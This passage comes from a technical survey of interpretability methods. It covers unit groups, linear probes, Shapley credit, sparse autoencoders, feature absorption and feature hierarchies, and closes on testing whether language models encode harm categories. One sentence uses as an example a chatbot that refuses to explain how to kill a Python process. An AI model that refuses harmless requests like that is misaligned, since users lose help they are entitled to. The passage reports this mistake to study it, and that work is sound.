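Dalal and colleagues expected information to be spread over several units, and they tested whether groups of units are better detectors than single units. A group counts as active only if all its units are. "Skyscraper" occurs in the labels of four units, and the rates for activations above zero are as follows.

| Units that must all activate | Skyscraper pictures | Other pictures |
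|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% |
| 22 and 54 | 97.2% | 47.4% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% |

If one picture in ten shows a skyscraper, about 17% of unit 22's activations come from skyscrapers, compared with 41% for the full group. Among the ADE20K photographs with added annotations, the full group activated for only 3.0% of those without a skyscraper.

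The gain is smaller than it would be if the units made unrelated mistakes. Units 22, 54 and 63 activate for 54.9%, 70.4% and 51.6% of the other pictures, respectively. If they did so independently, all three would activate together for 20% of those pictures, but they do for 29.1%. Presumably they react to some of the same things, such as other large buildings.

It is also unclear whether four units are better than one unit with a stricter threshold. With the threshold at 20% of its maximum activation, unit 22 alone activates for 21.9% of the other pictures, and at 40%, for about 1%. A fair comparison would require knowing how many skyscrapers it still detects at those thresholds, but those rates are unpublished.

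Dalal and colleagues tested only groups of units whose labels have related meanings, because testing every possible group would take too long. Each of the 64 units can be in or out, so there are 2⁶⁴ groups, or about 18 quintillion. A computer that checked a million groups per second would need about 585,000 years. Leaving out the 14 silent units would reduce this to 36 years, but that is for a single concept in a very small layer.

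This shortcut works for skyscrapers because several units already respond to them fairly well. It would fail in the 64-unit example because no unit would have the concept as its label, so there would be nothing to group.

Requiring every unit to activate would fail there too, because the chance that all 64 units are active is less than one in ten billion, even on a picture with the concept. A detector for a widely spread concept has to add up weak evidence from many units. Counting the active units does this and works far better, since on average about 44 are active with the concept and 32 without it.

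### Linear probes and concept regions

A *linear probe* does this with a weight for each unit. Its score for an input is

s(h) = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₘhₘ + b,

where h₁ to hₘ are the layer's activations, v₁ to vₘ the weights and b a constant. A score above zero counts as a detection. A program learns the weights from examples with and without the concept, so nobody has to decide beforehand which units matter. The network under study stays unchanged. Researchers who work on image classifiers often call the list of weights a *concept activation vector*, or CAV.

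The boundary between "present" and "absent" is flat in a linear probe. That is a poor fit if the concept appears in several separate clusters, as crosswalks might if daytime and night-time photographs produced very different activations. A *concept activation region*, or CAR, allows a curved boundary. The version in the scene classifier study compares a new picture's activations h with those of each training picture h′, using the similarity

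k(h, h′) = exp(−γ ‖h − h′‖²),

where ‖h − h′‖ is the distance between the two sets of activations and γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The most informative training pictures then vote for or against the concept, and closer ones count for more.

Dalal and colleagues trained both kinds of classifier on the 64 units. For each concept, they collected photographs with and without it, trained on 80% of them and measured accuracy on the rest.

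| Source of the concepts | Number of concepts | Mean accuracy, CAV | Mean accuracy, CAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 69 | 0.915 | 0.915 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 22 | 0.916 | 0.926 |
| GPT-4 | 21 | 0.876 | 0.889 |

For the induced concepts, curved boundaries were no better than flat ones on average. The difference between concept induction and CLIP-Dissect could easily be due to chance. Dalal and colleagues argue that concept induction is ahead, citing the 0.960 average of its 22 best concepts with the linear probe. This comparison isn't fair, because picking the best 22 of 69 concepts after seeing the scores raises the average.

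The probes did well even on concepts that had failed as labels for single units. The 69 concepts are the separate names in ECII's labels, with "dishcloth, toaster" counting as two. Only 28 of the names occur in a label that passed the 80% rule. The mean accuracy across all 69 was 0.915, so the other 41 must have averaged at least about 0.86, even if the probes for those 28 were perfect. The layer as a whole therefore contains information related to many concepts whose assigned units are poor detectors.

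### What a probe's accuracy leaves open

"Related to" is as far as the result goes. The network learned to tell kitchens from bathrooms, and most photographs of toasters show kitchens. A probe for toasters could therefore get a high score by detecting kitchens. The mix of test pictures matters as well, since accuracy has the same weakness as coverage when few of them show the concept. (Dalal and colleagues did check with cross-validation that every probe beat chance.)

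A probe may also score well mostly because of what it learned in its own training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to check for this in language models. Suppose a probe identifies parts of speech. For the *control task*, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. A new probe can only get these assignments right by memorizing them word by word. Hewitt and Liang subtract its accuracy from that of the original probe. A small difference means that the original probe could have got its score by memorizing too. They found that probes with a hidden layer were often good at the control task, while linear probes were less so.

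A researcher could easily run the same check with photographs by assigning each of the 69 search terms at random to group A or group B, training a probe to tell the groups apart, and testing it on new photographs from the same searches. Because the groups have no meaning, high accuracy would show that a probe can learn almost any grouping of these search terms from 64 activations.

An untrained network is also a useful comparison. Shi and colleagues note that linear probes can recover many properties of the input from layers with random weights. Random weights mix up the input without destroying it. If a probe does as well on an untrained copy of the network as on the trained one, training hasn't added anything that the probe can detect.

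A probe that passes all these checks still does not show that the network uses the concept. Shi and colleagues grade claims about concepts on a six-step scale, and a successful probe supports only the first two steps: that the layer carries information about the concept, and that a certain kind of decoder can recover it accurately. The claim that the network uses the concept is on the fifth step and requires an intervention, such as changing the activations along the concept's direction.

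A low score for a linear probe also doesn't prove that the concept is missing. In the example of two concepts that share a unit, the best linear probe can account for only half of the variation in either concept, no matter how rare they are. But a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers both almost perfectly when they are rare.

### Probes for a whole hierarchy

A probe needs labelled examples of its concept, and a class hierarchy can supply them for general classes as well as specific ones. Wang and colleagues use WordNet this way in HINT, their method for finding which units contribute to which classes.

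HINT first estimates which positions in a photograph matter most for a class by calculating how strongly small changes in the layer would affect the network's response. It collects the activations at those positions and trains a linear classifier for each class to separate that class's activations from those for other classes and the background. It then divides the credit for each classifier's performance among the units.

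Credit is hard to divide among units because a unit that is useless alone can be valuable when combined with others. Suppose unit A rises with the concept and with the picture's brightness, while unit B measures only brightness. Subtracting B from A then isolates the concept. Guessing whether the concept is present might be right 50% of the time, using A alone 75%, using B alone 50%, and using both 100%.

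The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, is the average improvement that a unit brings over all the orders in which one could add the units. Unit A improves accuracy by 25 points if it comes first and by 50 if it comes second, so its value is 37.5. Unit B improves it by 0 or 25, so its value is 12.5. The two values add up to the total improvement of 50 points. (HINT measures changes in the classifier's output instead of its accuracy. It also estimates the average from random groups, because a layer of several hundred units has far too many groups to try.)

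Unit B gets credit here although it doesn't respond to the concept at all. A high Shapley value therefore suggests that a unit helps with a class, but it is a poor reason to label the unit with that class.

Wang and colleagues looked at the ten units with the highest values for each class in VGG-19 and found that birds and cars shared unit 199. When they ran the bird classifier on pictures of cars, it responded to the wheels.

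Another experiment suggests that this classifier partly detects shapes. Wang and colleagues altered 300 pictures of things other than birds so that VGG-19 would classify them as birds. In most of them, the bird classifier responded to pointed shapes that were already in the picture. They then trained a new classifier on those regions alone. It located real birds in 64.3% of pictures, compared with 70.1% for the original classifier.

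HINT also gives some idea of how widely networks spread a class across units. WordNet has a very general class called "whole", which includes animals, people and plants. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers for it using different shares of a layer's units, starting with those that had the highest Shapley values, and measured how often the classifiers located the object in a photograph.

| Share of units | VGG-16 (512 units) | ResNet-50 (1,024 units) |
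|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.7% | 59.7% |
| 20% | 66.1% | 66.6% |
| 40% | 64.4% | 69.4% |
| 80% | 62.6% | 70.7% |

In VGG-16, about 50 units give as much accuracy as 400, while in ResNet-50, accuracy keeps rising as more units are added. The two networks seem to spread the same class to different degrees, so a method that works on one may do worse on the other. The scores only rank the units and don't show how many carry a class. Wang and colleagues chose to look at the top ten.

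In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (2021), de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used ontologies, which are class hierarchies with additional logical rules. They trained small classifiers, called mapping networks, to predict from an image classifier's activations whether each concept in an ontology applied to the image. A reasoner can then combine the predictions. For example, suppose an ontology defines a war train as a train with both a reinforced car and a passenger car. If the mapping networks detect both cars and the image classifier outputs "war train", the reasoner can use the definition to justify that output.

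The rules also provide a check that separate probes lack. If the probe for "husky" is positive and the one for "dog" is negative, at least one of them is wrong. But a valid justification shows only that the answer follows from the detected concepts. The image classifier may have reached the same answer another way, such as by recognizing a colour that all the war trains share.

In language models, the hierarchy itself may have a geometric counterpart. Park and colleagues looked for one in 2024, in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They estimated a direction for each of more than 900 WordNet classes in Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, using the vectors by which these models score possible next words. According to their theory, the step from a class to one of its subclasses should be at right angles to the class itself:

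w_animal · (w_mammal − w_animal) = 0.

Moving from "animal" to "mammal" or "bird" then adds detail without changing how strongly the vector points towards "animal". This suits the relation "is a kind of", since mammals and birds are equally animals. Park and colleagues found that the estimated directions largely fit this pattern.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, so the pattern is meaningful only when compared with randomly grouped words. The vectors also belong to the model's vocabulary and are the same for every input, so they can show how a model arranges the words for animals but not whether it has recognized an animal in a particular text. Finding that out requires a probe on the activations.

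### Evidence that a few units can be enough

Some units stand for a single concept fairly well, but they seem uncommon. Knauer and Rodner (*In Search of Grandmother Cells*, 2026) looked for such units in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it the records of emergency patients and compared its units with diagnoses from the International Classification of Diseases, a hierarchy in which heart failure comes under diseases of the circulatory system. For each unit, they calculated what share of its total association with the diagnoses belonged to a single one. The highest share was 0.73, so no unit was exclusive to one diagnosis.

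*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), a follow-up with a newer version of TabPFN, found that less than 1% of units had a statistically significant link to a concept that was both strong and selective. It also warns that selectivity depends on how many concepts are compared. The 24 broadest diagnoses scored higher than the 354 most specific ones simply because each was compared with fewer others. Using such a score to compare levels of a class hierarchy will therefore tend to make units look more selective for general classes.

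In language models, a unit can detect a concept well and still have little effect on the model's performance. Shi and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Gurnee and colleagues limited probes to a few units at a time and found single units that detected French text. Switching off one such unit raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 8% in a model with 70 million weights. In a model about a hundred times larger, switching off a French unit raised the loss by only 0.2%.

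The best evidence for small sets of units comes from work on *circuits*, which are sets of units that account for a model's behaviour on some task. Most researchers believed that circuits built from individual units would be too large to be useful, so they used the features of sparse autoencoders instead. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this belief on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta.

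Arora and colleagues mainly tested grammatical agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". They estimated how much each unit contributed to this preference and kept those that contributed most as the circuit. They then set all the other units to their average values and measured how much of the preference remained. They also set only the circuit's units to their averages, which should remove the preference if the circuit isn't missing anything important.

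About 100 units were enough to control the model's choice, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. The model has more than 450,000 units of this type. The circuits were about as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features.

The researchers measured the units inside each layer, just after the function that acts on every unit separately. When they instead measured after the layer had mixed these units together, the circuits were about 100 times larger. This fits the argument by Elhage and colleagues that there is reason to expect concepts to line up with units only where such a function acts on the units.

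Arora and colleagues also asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 units with a large effect on the answer and picked out 23 whose descriptions, written earlier by another program, seemed meaningful. These formed six groups, with names such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, adjusting a single unit in the "say a capital" group changed most of the answers from the capital to the state.

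This is good evidence that the model uses these units, which is more than a probe can provide. It is weaker evidence that one can label them. A hundred units is a small share of 450,000, but if grammatical number takes a hundred units to represent, it is still a distributed concept. The experiments also don't show what else those units do. A unit that is essential for verb endings may be just as active in a passage about chemistry, and a test using only short sentences about secretaries and cars wouldn't show that.

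Some descriptions match their units only loosely. One unit in the "Dallas" group has a description that mainly mentions Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group is described as "words ending in 'un'". Someone with only the descriptions would have had trouble guessing what either unit does for this question.

Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily. But they recommend trying a model's own units before training a sparse autoencoder, because an autoencoder reproduces the activations imperfectly and its features can also be polysemantic.

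## Labelling the features of sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to undo superposition, in which concepts share units. They train the autoencoder on a layer's activations once the network is finished. The autoencoder rewrites each set of activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. If the dictionary has a direction for dogs, a single number, instead of a pattern across many units, gives the strength of "dog" in the input. That number is a *feature*, and researchers can label it with the same methods they use for units.

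### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let x be the list of a layer's *n* activations on some input. The autoencoder computes

z = W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc

a = max(0, z)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec.

The first two lines are the encoder, which turns x into *d* feature activations, where *d* is usually several times *n*. The third line is the decoder, which tries to rebuild x from them. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the b terms are constants. Training adjusts all the weights to minimize the loss

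‖x − x̂‖² + λ (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_d).

The first part measures the error in the rebuilt activations. The second part is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total feature activation and has a weight λ that the researcher sets. A common variant, Top-K, has no penalty and instead keeps only the *k* largest feature activations for each input, setting the rest to zero. Neither version needs labelled data.

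The penalty is what makes the features useful. Recall the two polysemantic units, one active for dogs and car wheels and the other for dogs and table lamps. A dog gives the activations (1, 1), a wheel (1, 0) and a lamp (0, 1). With only a wheel direction and a lamp direction, the autoencoder could still rebuild the dog, by activating both features at strength 1 for a penalty of 2λ. If it also has the direction (0.71, 0.71), it needs one feature at strength 1.41, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. So training favours a separate dog feature, provided dogs are common enough to be worth a place in the dictionary. (The directions all have length 1. Otherwise training could cheat the penalty with longer directions and smaller activations.)

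Three features with one-word labels now replace two units that no single class described. A picture with both a wheel and a lamp would wrongly activate the dog feature, but that matters little if such pictures are rare.

In practice, whether a concept is best matched by a single feature depends partly on the kind of autoencoder. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, looked for features that matched ten classes of photograph and five star ratings of reviews. With the kind of autoencoder in the formulas above, 13 of the 15 concepts matched a combination of features better than any single feature. When matches from this kind and from Top-K autoencoders were compared, the best match for 12 of the 15 concepts was a single Top-K feature.

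### Labels from biological databases

Biology is well suited to labelling features from a curated hierarchy, because curators have spent decades recording what each gene does. Genes also have standard names, so there is no need to match variants such as "bush" and "bushes".

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on the gene activity of millions of single cells. Both read a cell as a list of genes. For Geneformer, each autoencoder turned the 1,152 activations at a gene's position into 4,608 features, with at most 32 active at once. Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated each feature most on average and searched the Gene Ontology and four other databases for classes containing surprisingly many of them.

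The measure of surprise is Fisher's exact test, which biologists call an *enrichment test* when they use it this way. Suppose there are N genes in all and K of them belong to the class. If the feature's top 20 were a random draw, the chance of finding *k* or more members among them would be

p = Σ C(K, i) · C(N − K, 20 − i) / C(N, 20), summed over i from k to 20,

where C(m, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from m. Say that 200 of 10,000 genes take part in cell division. A random 20 would contain 0.4 of them on average. Two would be unremarkable (p = 0.06), but five would be very unlikely (p = 0.000037).

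The program tests each feature against a great many classes, so these p-values need correcting for the number of candidates, just as INVERT's do. Kendiukhov used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ 0.05 · i / m,

and accepts it along with everything before it. This keeps the expected share of false matches among the accepted ones at or below 5%. With 5,000 classes, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.00001 to pass alone, so cell division would fail. It would pass if three other classes had even smaller p-values, because the limit for the fourth is 0.00004.

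Of Geneformer's 82,525 features, 52.4% matched at least one class, compared with 31.0% of scGPT's 24,527. One Geneformer feature had MKI67, CENPF, TOP2A, CDK1 and AURKB among its top genes and matched classes for cell division. Simpler methods would have missed most of these features, since only 189 lay close to any of the 50 directions along which a layer's activations vary most. Of those 189, 27 had a match.

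A match is still a fairly weak label. Each matched Geneformer feature had nearly eight matches on average, partly because a gene in a narrow class also belongs to the broader classes above it, so someone has to choose among them. The test is also easy to pass, because it compares the top genes with a random draw, and genes that work together tend to be active together in any cell. A match can also be misleading. One feature matched "B cell activation", although all the cells behind it came from K562, a line of leukaemia cells that are not B cells.

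Kendiukhov also tested what the features do by setting them to zero. In Geneformer, this changed the model's output for genes in a feature's labelled class more than for other genes, by a median factor of 2.36 across 50 features. (The factor was 0.98 for scGPT, but that test replaced the real expression levels with a constant.) Another test used cells in which biologists had suppressed a single gene. For 48 of the suppressed genes, a database lists the genes they control. The features that responded to the suppression matched these known targets for only three of the 48. So a label such as "cell division" may correctly name a group of genes that are active together, even if the model contains little information about which gene controls which.

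In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) used a stricter test for labels. They trained RumiFold, a language model, to predict the shapes of proteins and answer questions about them. They then trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on the values that the model reads when it answers, and compared the features with annotations from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database, including Gene Ontology terms, enzyme classes and types of binding site. They labelled a feature only if it predicted the annotation on held-out proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size could.

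By this rule, 13.7% of the features received a label, against 1.1% for the untrained dictionary, so perhaps one label in twelve is of a kind that an untrained dictionary would also produce. The 13.7% isn't comparable with Geneformer's 52.4%, because prediction on new proteins is a much harder test than enrichment in a top 20. Some of the labels are very precise. For example, one feature identifies the histidines that bind ubiquinone, with an F1 of 0.96.

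A higher share of labelled features doesn't necessarily mean a better set. An autoencoder trained on RumiFold's input, which comes from a separate protein encoder, had labels for 21.3% of its features, but most of these detected families of proteins. It had dedicated features for 7 of 69 kinds of active site, the place where an enzyme does its chemistry, while the autoencoder trained on RumiFold's own values had them for 19. Lu and colleagues add that a missing Swiss-Prot annotation counts as a negative, the same problem as with the unmarked crosswalks. They also say that they have not yet tested any feature by removing it.

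### How a general feature falls silent

The reduction in penalty that gave dogs their own feature causes trouble when concepts form a hierarchy. Suppose a layer represents a dog as x = g + s, where g is a direction present for every animal and s is a direction present only for dogs. The two directions are perpendicular and have length 1. An autoencoder with an "animal" feature along g and a "dog" feature along s would activate both, for a penalty of 2λ. It can reduce the penalty by 0.59λ if the dog feature points along g + s instead, so that it also covers the animal part.

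Then "animal" must not activate on dogs, or the animal part would count twice. The encoder can do this by giving "animal" the weights g − s. On a dog, these weights yield (g − s) · (g + s) = 1 − 1 = 0. On a horse, which has g and some direction of its own, they yield 1. The feature then activates for every animal except dogs. Chanin and colleagues described this failure in language models in 2024 and called it *feature absorption*.

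If the dictionary is large enough, cats, horses and birds may each get a feature that also includes what all animals share. A separate "animal" feature is then redundant and may disappear. This is one cause of *feature splitting*, in which several narrow features in a larger dictionary replace a broad feature in a smaller one.

An absorbed feature is easy to mislabel. Suppose that, of 100 photographs, 20 show a dog, 12 a cat, 4 a horse, 4 a bird and 60 no animal. The absorbed "animal" feature activates only for the 20 photographs of cats, horses and birds. The candidate labels score as follows.

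| Label | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Animal ⊓ ¬Dog | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the search allows only single classes, the feature gets the label "cat". New photographs would seem to confirm this label, because every cat activates the feature and only 8 of the 88 pictures without a cat do. A search that allows "not" finds the right description, non-dog animals, and this is one of the few cases where a compound class expression is clearly justified. But the description might lead a reader to think that the network has a concept of non-dog animals, which it may not. The exclusion of dogs comes from the autoencoder's penalty.

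A person who looks only at the pictures that activate the feature would probably label it "animal". That label is closer to the truth about the network, but anyone who used the feature as an animal detector would miss every dog. The average activation rate on animals can still be high if dogs are a small share of the test pictures. A class hierarchy lists the classes below "animal", so a researcher can find the gap by measuring the activation rate for each class separately. A general feature for harmful requests would need the same check on fraud, hate speech and every other category of harm.

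### Absorption in a language model

Zhang and colleagues measured absorption in 36 public autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They used a task from Chanin and colleagues in which the general concept is the first letter of a token, a word or fragment of a word that the model takes as input. A linear probe can recover the first letter from the layer's activations with 95.8% accuracy. A token counts as absorbed if the probe identifies its first letter correctly, the letter's own features are inactive, and another active feature contributes the letter's direction instead.

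In Top-K autoencoders with about 65,000 features, of which 20 to 40 were active per token, 22% to 32% of the correctly classified tokens were absorbed on average. With 160 or more active, no Top-K autoencoder exceeded 2.4%. Allowing more features to be active seems like an easy cure, but it has a price. These are the results for the 65,000-feature Top-K autoencoders, averaged over the letters:

| Active features per token | General feature active when a specific one is | Precision of the general feature |
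|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41% | 0.80 |
| 160 | 91% | 0.42 |
| 640 | 99% | 0.16 |

At 640, a letter's main feature activates, on average, for at least half the tokens of each of nearly nine letters, so it hardly identifies any of them. The same pair of features can look like absorption, a proper hierarchy or polysemanticity, depending on a setting of the autoencoder. Anyone making a claim about the hierarchy "in the model" should at least state that setting.

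Real absorption also fits a hierarchy less neatly than the example of dogs and animals. In a smaller autoencoder, the feature for "s" missed 682 test tokens that start with s. One other feature absorbed 306 of them. It responds to "st" anywhere in a token, as in "estanding" and "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens it responds to start with s. Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other. As evidence, they report that none of 7,067 absorbing features lies inside the general feature it replaces.

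That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because a feature that activates where the general one doesn't will tend to lie outside it, whatever the two concepts mean. Better evidence is that about half of the tokens that activate an absorbing feature don't start with the letter.

### What a hierarchy of features should satisfy

Several groups have designed autoencoders to learn hierarchies. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven requirements and a score for each. In the table, a "parent" is a general feature and its "children" are the more specific features below it.

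| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| Each feature has an understandable meaning | Average similarity of the pictures that activate it |
| Children are more specific than parents | Share of links where the child's pictures are more alike than the parent's |
| Siblings resemble one another | Average similarity of the children's top pictures |
| An active child implies an active parent | Share of the child's activations where the parent is active too |
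| The parent is at least as strong as the child | Share of joint activations where this holds |
| An active parent usually has an active child | Share of the parent's activations where at least one child is active |
| Parent and child rise together | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest active child |

Ordinary absorption violates the fourth requirement. The last requirement is meant to rule out a milder form, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption, where the parent stays active but gets weaker as the child gets stronger. This can also make a label wrong. If "animal" is weakly active on dogs, a procedure that keeps only activations above 80% of the maximum will leave dogs out of the positives.

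They compared six sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs, each with about 6,144 features, on the activations of three image encoders. Only one design, H-SAE, comes with a hierarchy. For the others, they linked two features as parent and child if the parent was active for at least 90% of the child's activation, then pruned the result. The table gives the results for CLIP. Its coherence column is the first score in the list above.

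| Autoencoder | How it works | Features in the hierarchy | Of these, at the third level or deeper | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | The standard Top-K design | 2,120 | 80 | 0.616 |
| EWG-SAE | Different sparsity penalties for different groups of features | 974 | 3 | 0.530 |
| ArchMSAE | Small dictionaries nested inside larger ones | 1,012 | 2 | 0.455 |
| ActMSAE | Rebuilds x at several sparsity levels at once | 3,341 | 1,147 | 0.598 |
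| H-SAE | 361 fixed parents with 16 children each | 6,137 | 0 | Near random |
| MP-SAE | Picks features one at a time to explain what remains | 0 | 0 | None |

The standard design did well on specificity and on the similarity of siblings, but its parents seldom had an active child, and the activation strengths of parent and child agreed poorly. ActMSAE did better on both activation measures and was the only design with a substantial third level. In H-SAE, parents and children reliably activated together because the design forces them to, but the children were mostly meaningless. For example, one parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, and its children had no visible connection with either. Soft absorption appeared in every design that produced a hierarchy.

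Part of the depth of ActMSAE's hierarchy may come from repetition, since many of its "refinements" could be near-duplicates. For about 1,700 of its features, more than half of the pictures that activate either the feature or its closest sibling activate both.

The 90% rule also limits what these scores can reveal. If "dog" has absorbed "animal", the two are rarely active together, so the rule doesn't link them. The hierarchies therefore leave out the pairs with the worst absorption, which makes the fourth score high by construction.

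As a check, Grandien and colleagues applied the first three scores to the WordNet hierarchy of ImageNet's classes. Children were more specific than their parents in 94% of its links, so the specificity score does measure something sensible. It doesn't show whether a link means "is a kind of", though, and the researchers don't require that meaning. They count a tennis racket as a refinement of tennis, for example. In ActMSAE's hierarchy, "chicken" has roosters, hens and eggs below it, so a reasoner that treated the links as ⊑ would conclude that an egg is a chicken. "Pool" covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, presumably because CLIP learned from captions, where the same word describes all three.

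### Reading a hierarchy from features

Zhang and colleagues tried to recover "is a kind of" links from Gemma's features, and labelled the features first. They showed Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model, 30 tokens that activate a feature and 30 that don't, and asked for a rule of at most 20 words for telling them apart. In a separate query, Haiku was given only the rule and used it to sort new tokens. A rule passed if its accuracy on activating tokens and its accuracy on the others averaged at least 75%.

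In a random sample of 150 features, 79% received a rule, but only 26% received one that passed when tested on new tokens. Two thirds of the rules therefore failed, though each had presumably looked reasonable given the examples it was based on.

Even when a label passes, its score can overstate how well it fits the feature. A rule for the feature that best matched the letter "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was 0.55. The held-out sample contained fixed numbers of tokens from each group, so a rule that was too broad lost little of its score. The feature also activated for "getBean" and "listBox", so its meaning was not exactly "starts with b". Across all the autoencoders and letters, the closest feature matched its letter in only 5% of cases. Most of the others meant something like "the letter is near the start".

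To find a hierarchy, the researchers placed each feature under the smallest other feature that contained at least 70% of its tokens. They then tested on new tokens whether the narrower feature was a kind of the broader one. When the broader feature was specific, activating for less than 1% of all tokens, 70% of the 40 pairs passed. For instance, features for Reuters and CNN sat under one for news media. When the broader feature activated for more than 10% of tokens, only 3% of pairs passed. But 87% of the narrower features sat under one of these very broad ones. If the sampled rates hold generally, at most about 12% of all links are "is a kind of" relations. It makes sense to keep only the links to specific features.

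Results were much worse in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues started from 1,614 pairs of nested human concepts, such as "starts with st" inside "starts with s", and found the smallest feature that covered each concept. The narrower concept's feature lay properly inside the broader one's in only 0.8% of cases. In 39%, both concepts had the same feature. In 29%, neither feature contained the other. For example, tokens starting with "tw" belonged to the feature for "w" instead of the one for "t".

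Results for hierarchies of meaning were little better than those for spelling. Lists such as weekdays and months often had features of their own, but in 60% of cases these features lay outside the feature for their group, such as time. When the researchers replaced the lists with random subsets of the same groups, this happened only 13% of the time. The model processed each token by itself after a few spelling examples, so features that depend on the meaning of a whole sentence could not appear. A taxonomy of topics or requests would need a separate test on full passages of text.

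## How to test whether a model encodes a harm category

The claim that a language model "encodes fraud" is too vague to test. A researcher first has to decide which texts count as fraud, which layer to examine, what inputs to give the model and what "encodes" means. The researcher also has to choose a position in the text, because a language model computes separate activations for every token. Many choose the last token, whose activations can depend on all the text before it.

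A testable version might be that, at the last token of an English text, some unit in layer 20 is more active for requests for help with fraud than for requests for help with other crimes or for harmless texts about fraud. Researchers should write this hypothesis down before they look at any activations, because otherwise they can try thirty layers and report only the one that worked.

Saying that a model "encodes" a harm category can mean the same three things as labelling a unit with it: the category is *detectable* from the activations, a unit is *specific* to it, or the model *uses* it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists confusing these claims as a distinct type of error. For example, researchers may find that they can decode a concept from a network and then report that the network computes it.

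In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding sets similar conditions for activations to represent a property: they must carry information about it, and the model must use that information for some task. She adds that it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a program. If its "violence" unit is active on that request, the label helps explain the mistake as well as the correct refusals.

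*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the condition about errors. It also objects to tying representation to a single task, because a model's representation of a property should help explain its behaviour in many tasks. This matters for audits because a unit that tracks fraud when the model sorts emails may play no part when somebody asks the model to write a fraudulent one. The claim that a unit encodes fraud should therefore either name the task or cover several.

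### Why harm fits class hierarchies badly

WordNet and Wikipedia's categories sort things by kind. Rifles fall under "weapon", so a program can work out that a text about rifles is about weapons. "Request for help to hurt someone" is not this sort of class, because it depends on what the writer wants. Such a request may mention only ordinary objects, such as a kitchen knife, and a museum catalogue that lists hundreds of rifles can be harmless.

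Description logic could express the difference between mentioning fraud and asking for help with it. The expression ∃mentions.Fraud fits a scam script, a court report and a bank's warning to its customers, while ∃asksForHelpWith.Fraud fits only texts whose writers want to commit fraud. But somebody has to supply the facts about who is asking for what, because they can't be derived from "is a kind of" links.

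Under the hazard list from MLCommons, an association of companies and universities that makes AI benchmarks, whether a chatbot's response is acceptable depends heavily on how it uses its content. According to *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a response may describe a violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse one. A bank robber in a story may urge on his accomplice, but the chatbot may not urge on the user. Whether financial advice is acceptable depends on whether it includes a disclaimer, not on whether it is correct.

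Under the same rules, a false and damaging statement is defamation if its subject is alive and acceptable if the subject has been dead for at least 25 years. The definitions don't cover people who died more recently. A sentence can therefore change category without any change in its wording. A unit could match this rule only if the model encoded whether and when the person died.

Some definitions place the harm outside the text. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* treats stereotyping, demeaning and erasure as real-world effects of what a system does with language. A model can't detect those effects from its input. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this problem by classifying *hazards*, or potential sources of harm, and say their taxonomy is not meant for assessing the risk of actual harm. In these terms, what researchers call a harm category inside a model is a category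 of hazard.

### Taxonomies built for harm

Researchers and standards groups have built taxonomies specifically for harmful content and requests. *AIR 2024* is one of the most detailed. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) derives it from a line-by-line reading of eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies. The paper lists every risk the documents name and groups the risks by similarity and by the context in which the policies mention them.

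*SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) provides a smaller taxonomy and a set of test questions. The table compares these two taxonomies with the MLCommons list.

| Taxonomy | Categories at each level, broadest first | How the levels work |
|---|---|---|
| AIR 2024 | 4, 16, 45, 314 | Risks that policies treat together share a parent |
| SALAD-Bench | 6, 16, 66 | Some parents name an intent, others a type of content or a consequence |
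| MLCommons | 3, 12 | Hazards are physical, nonphysical or dependent on context |

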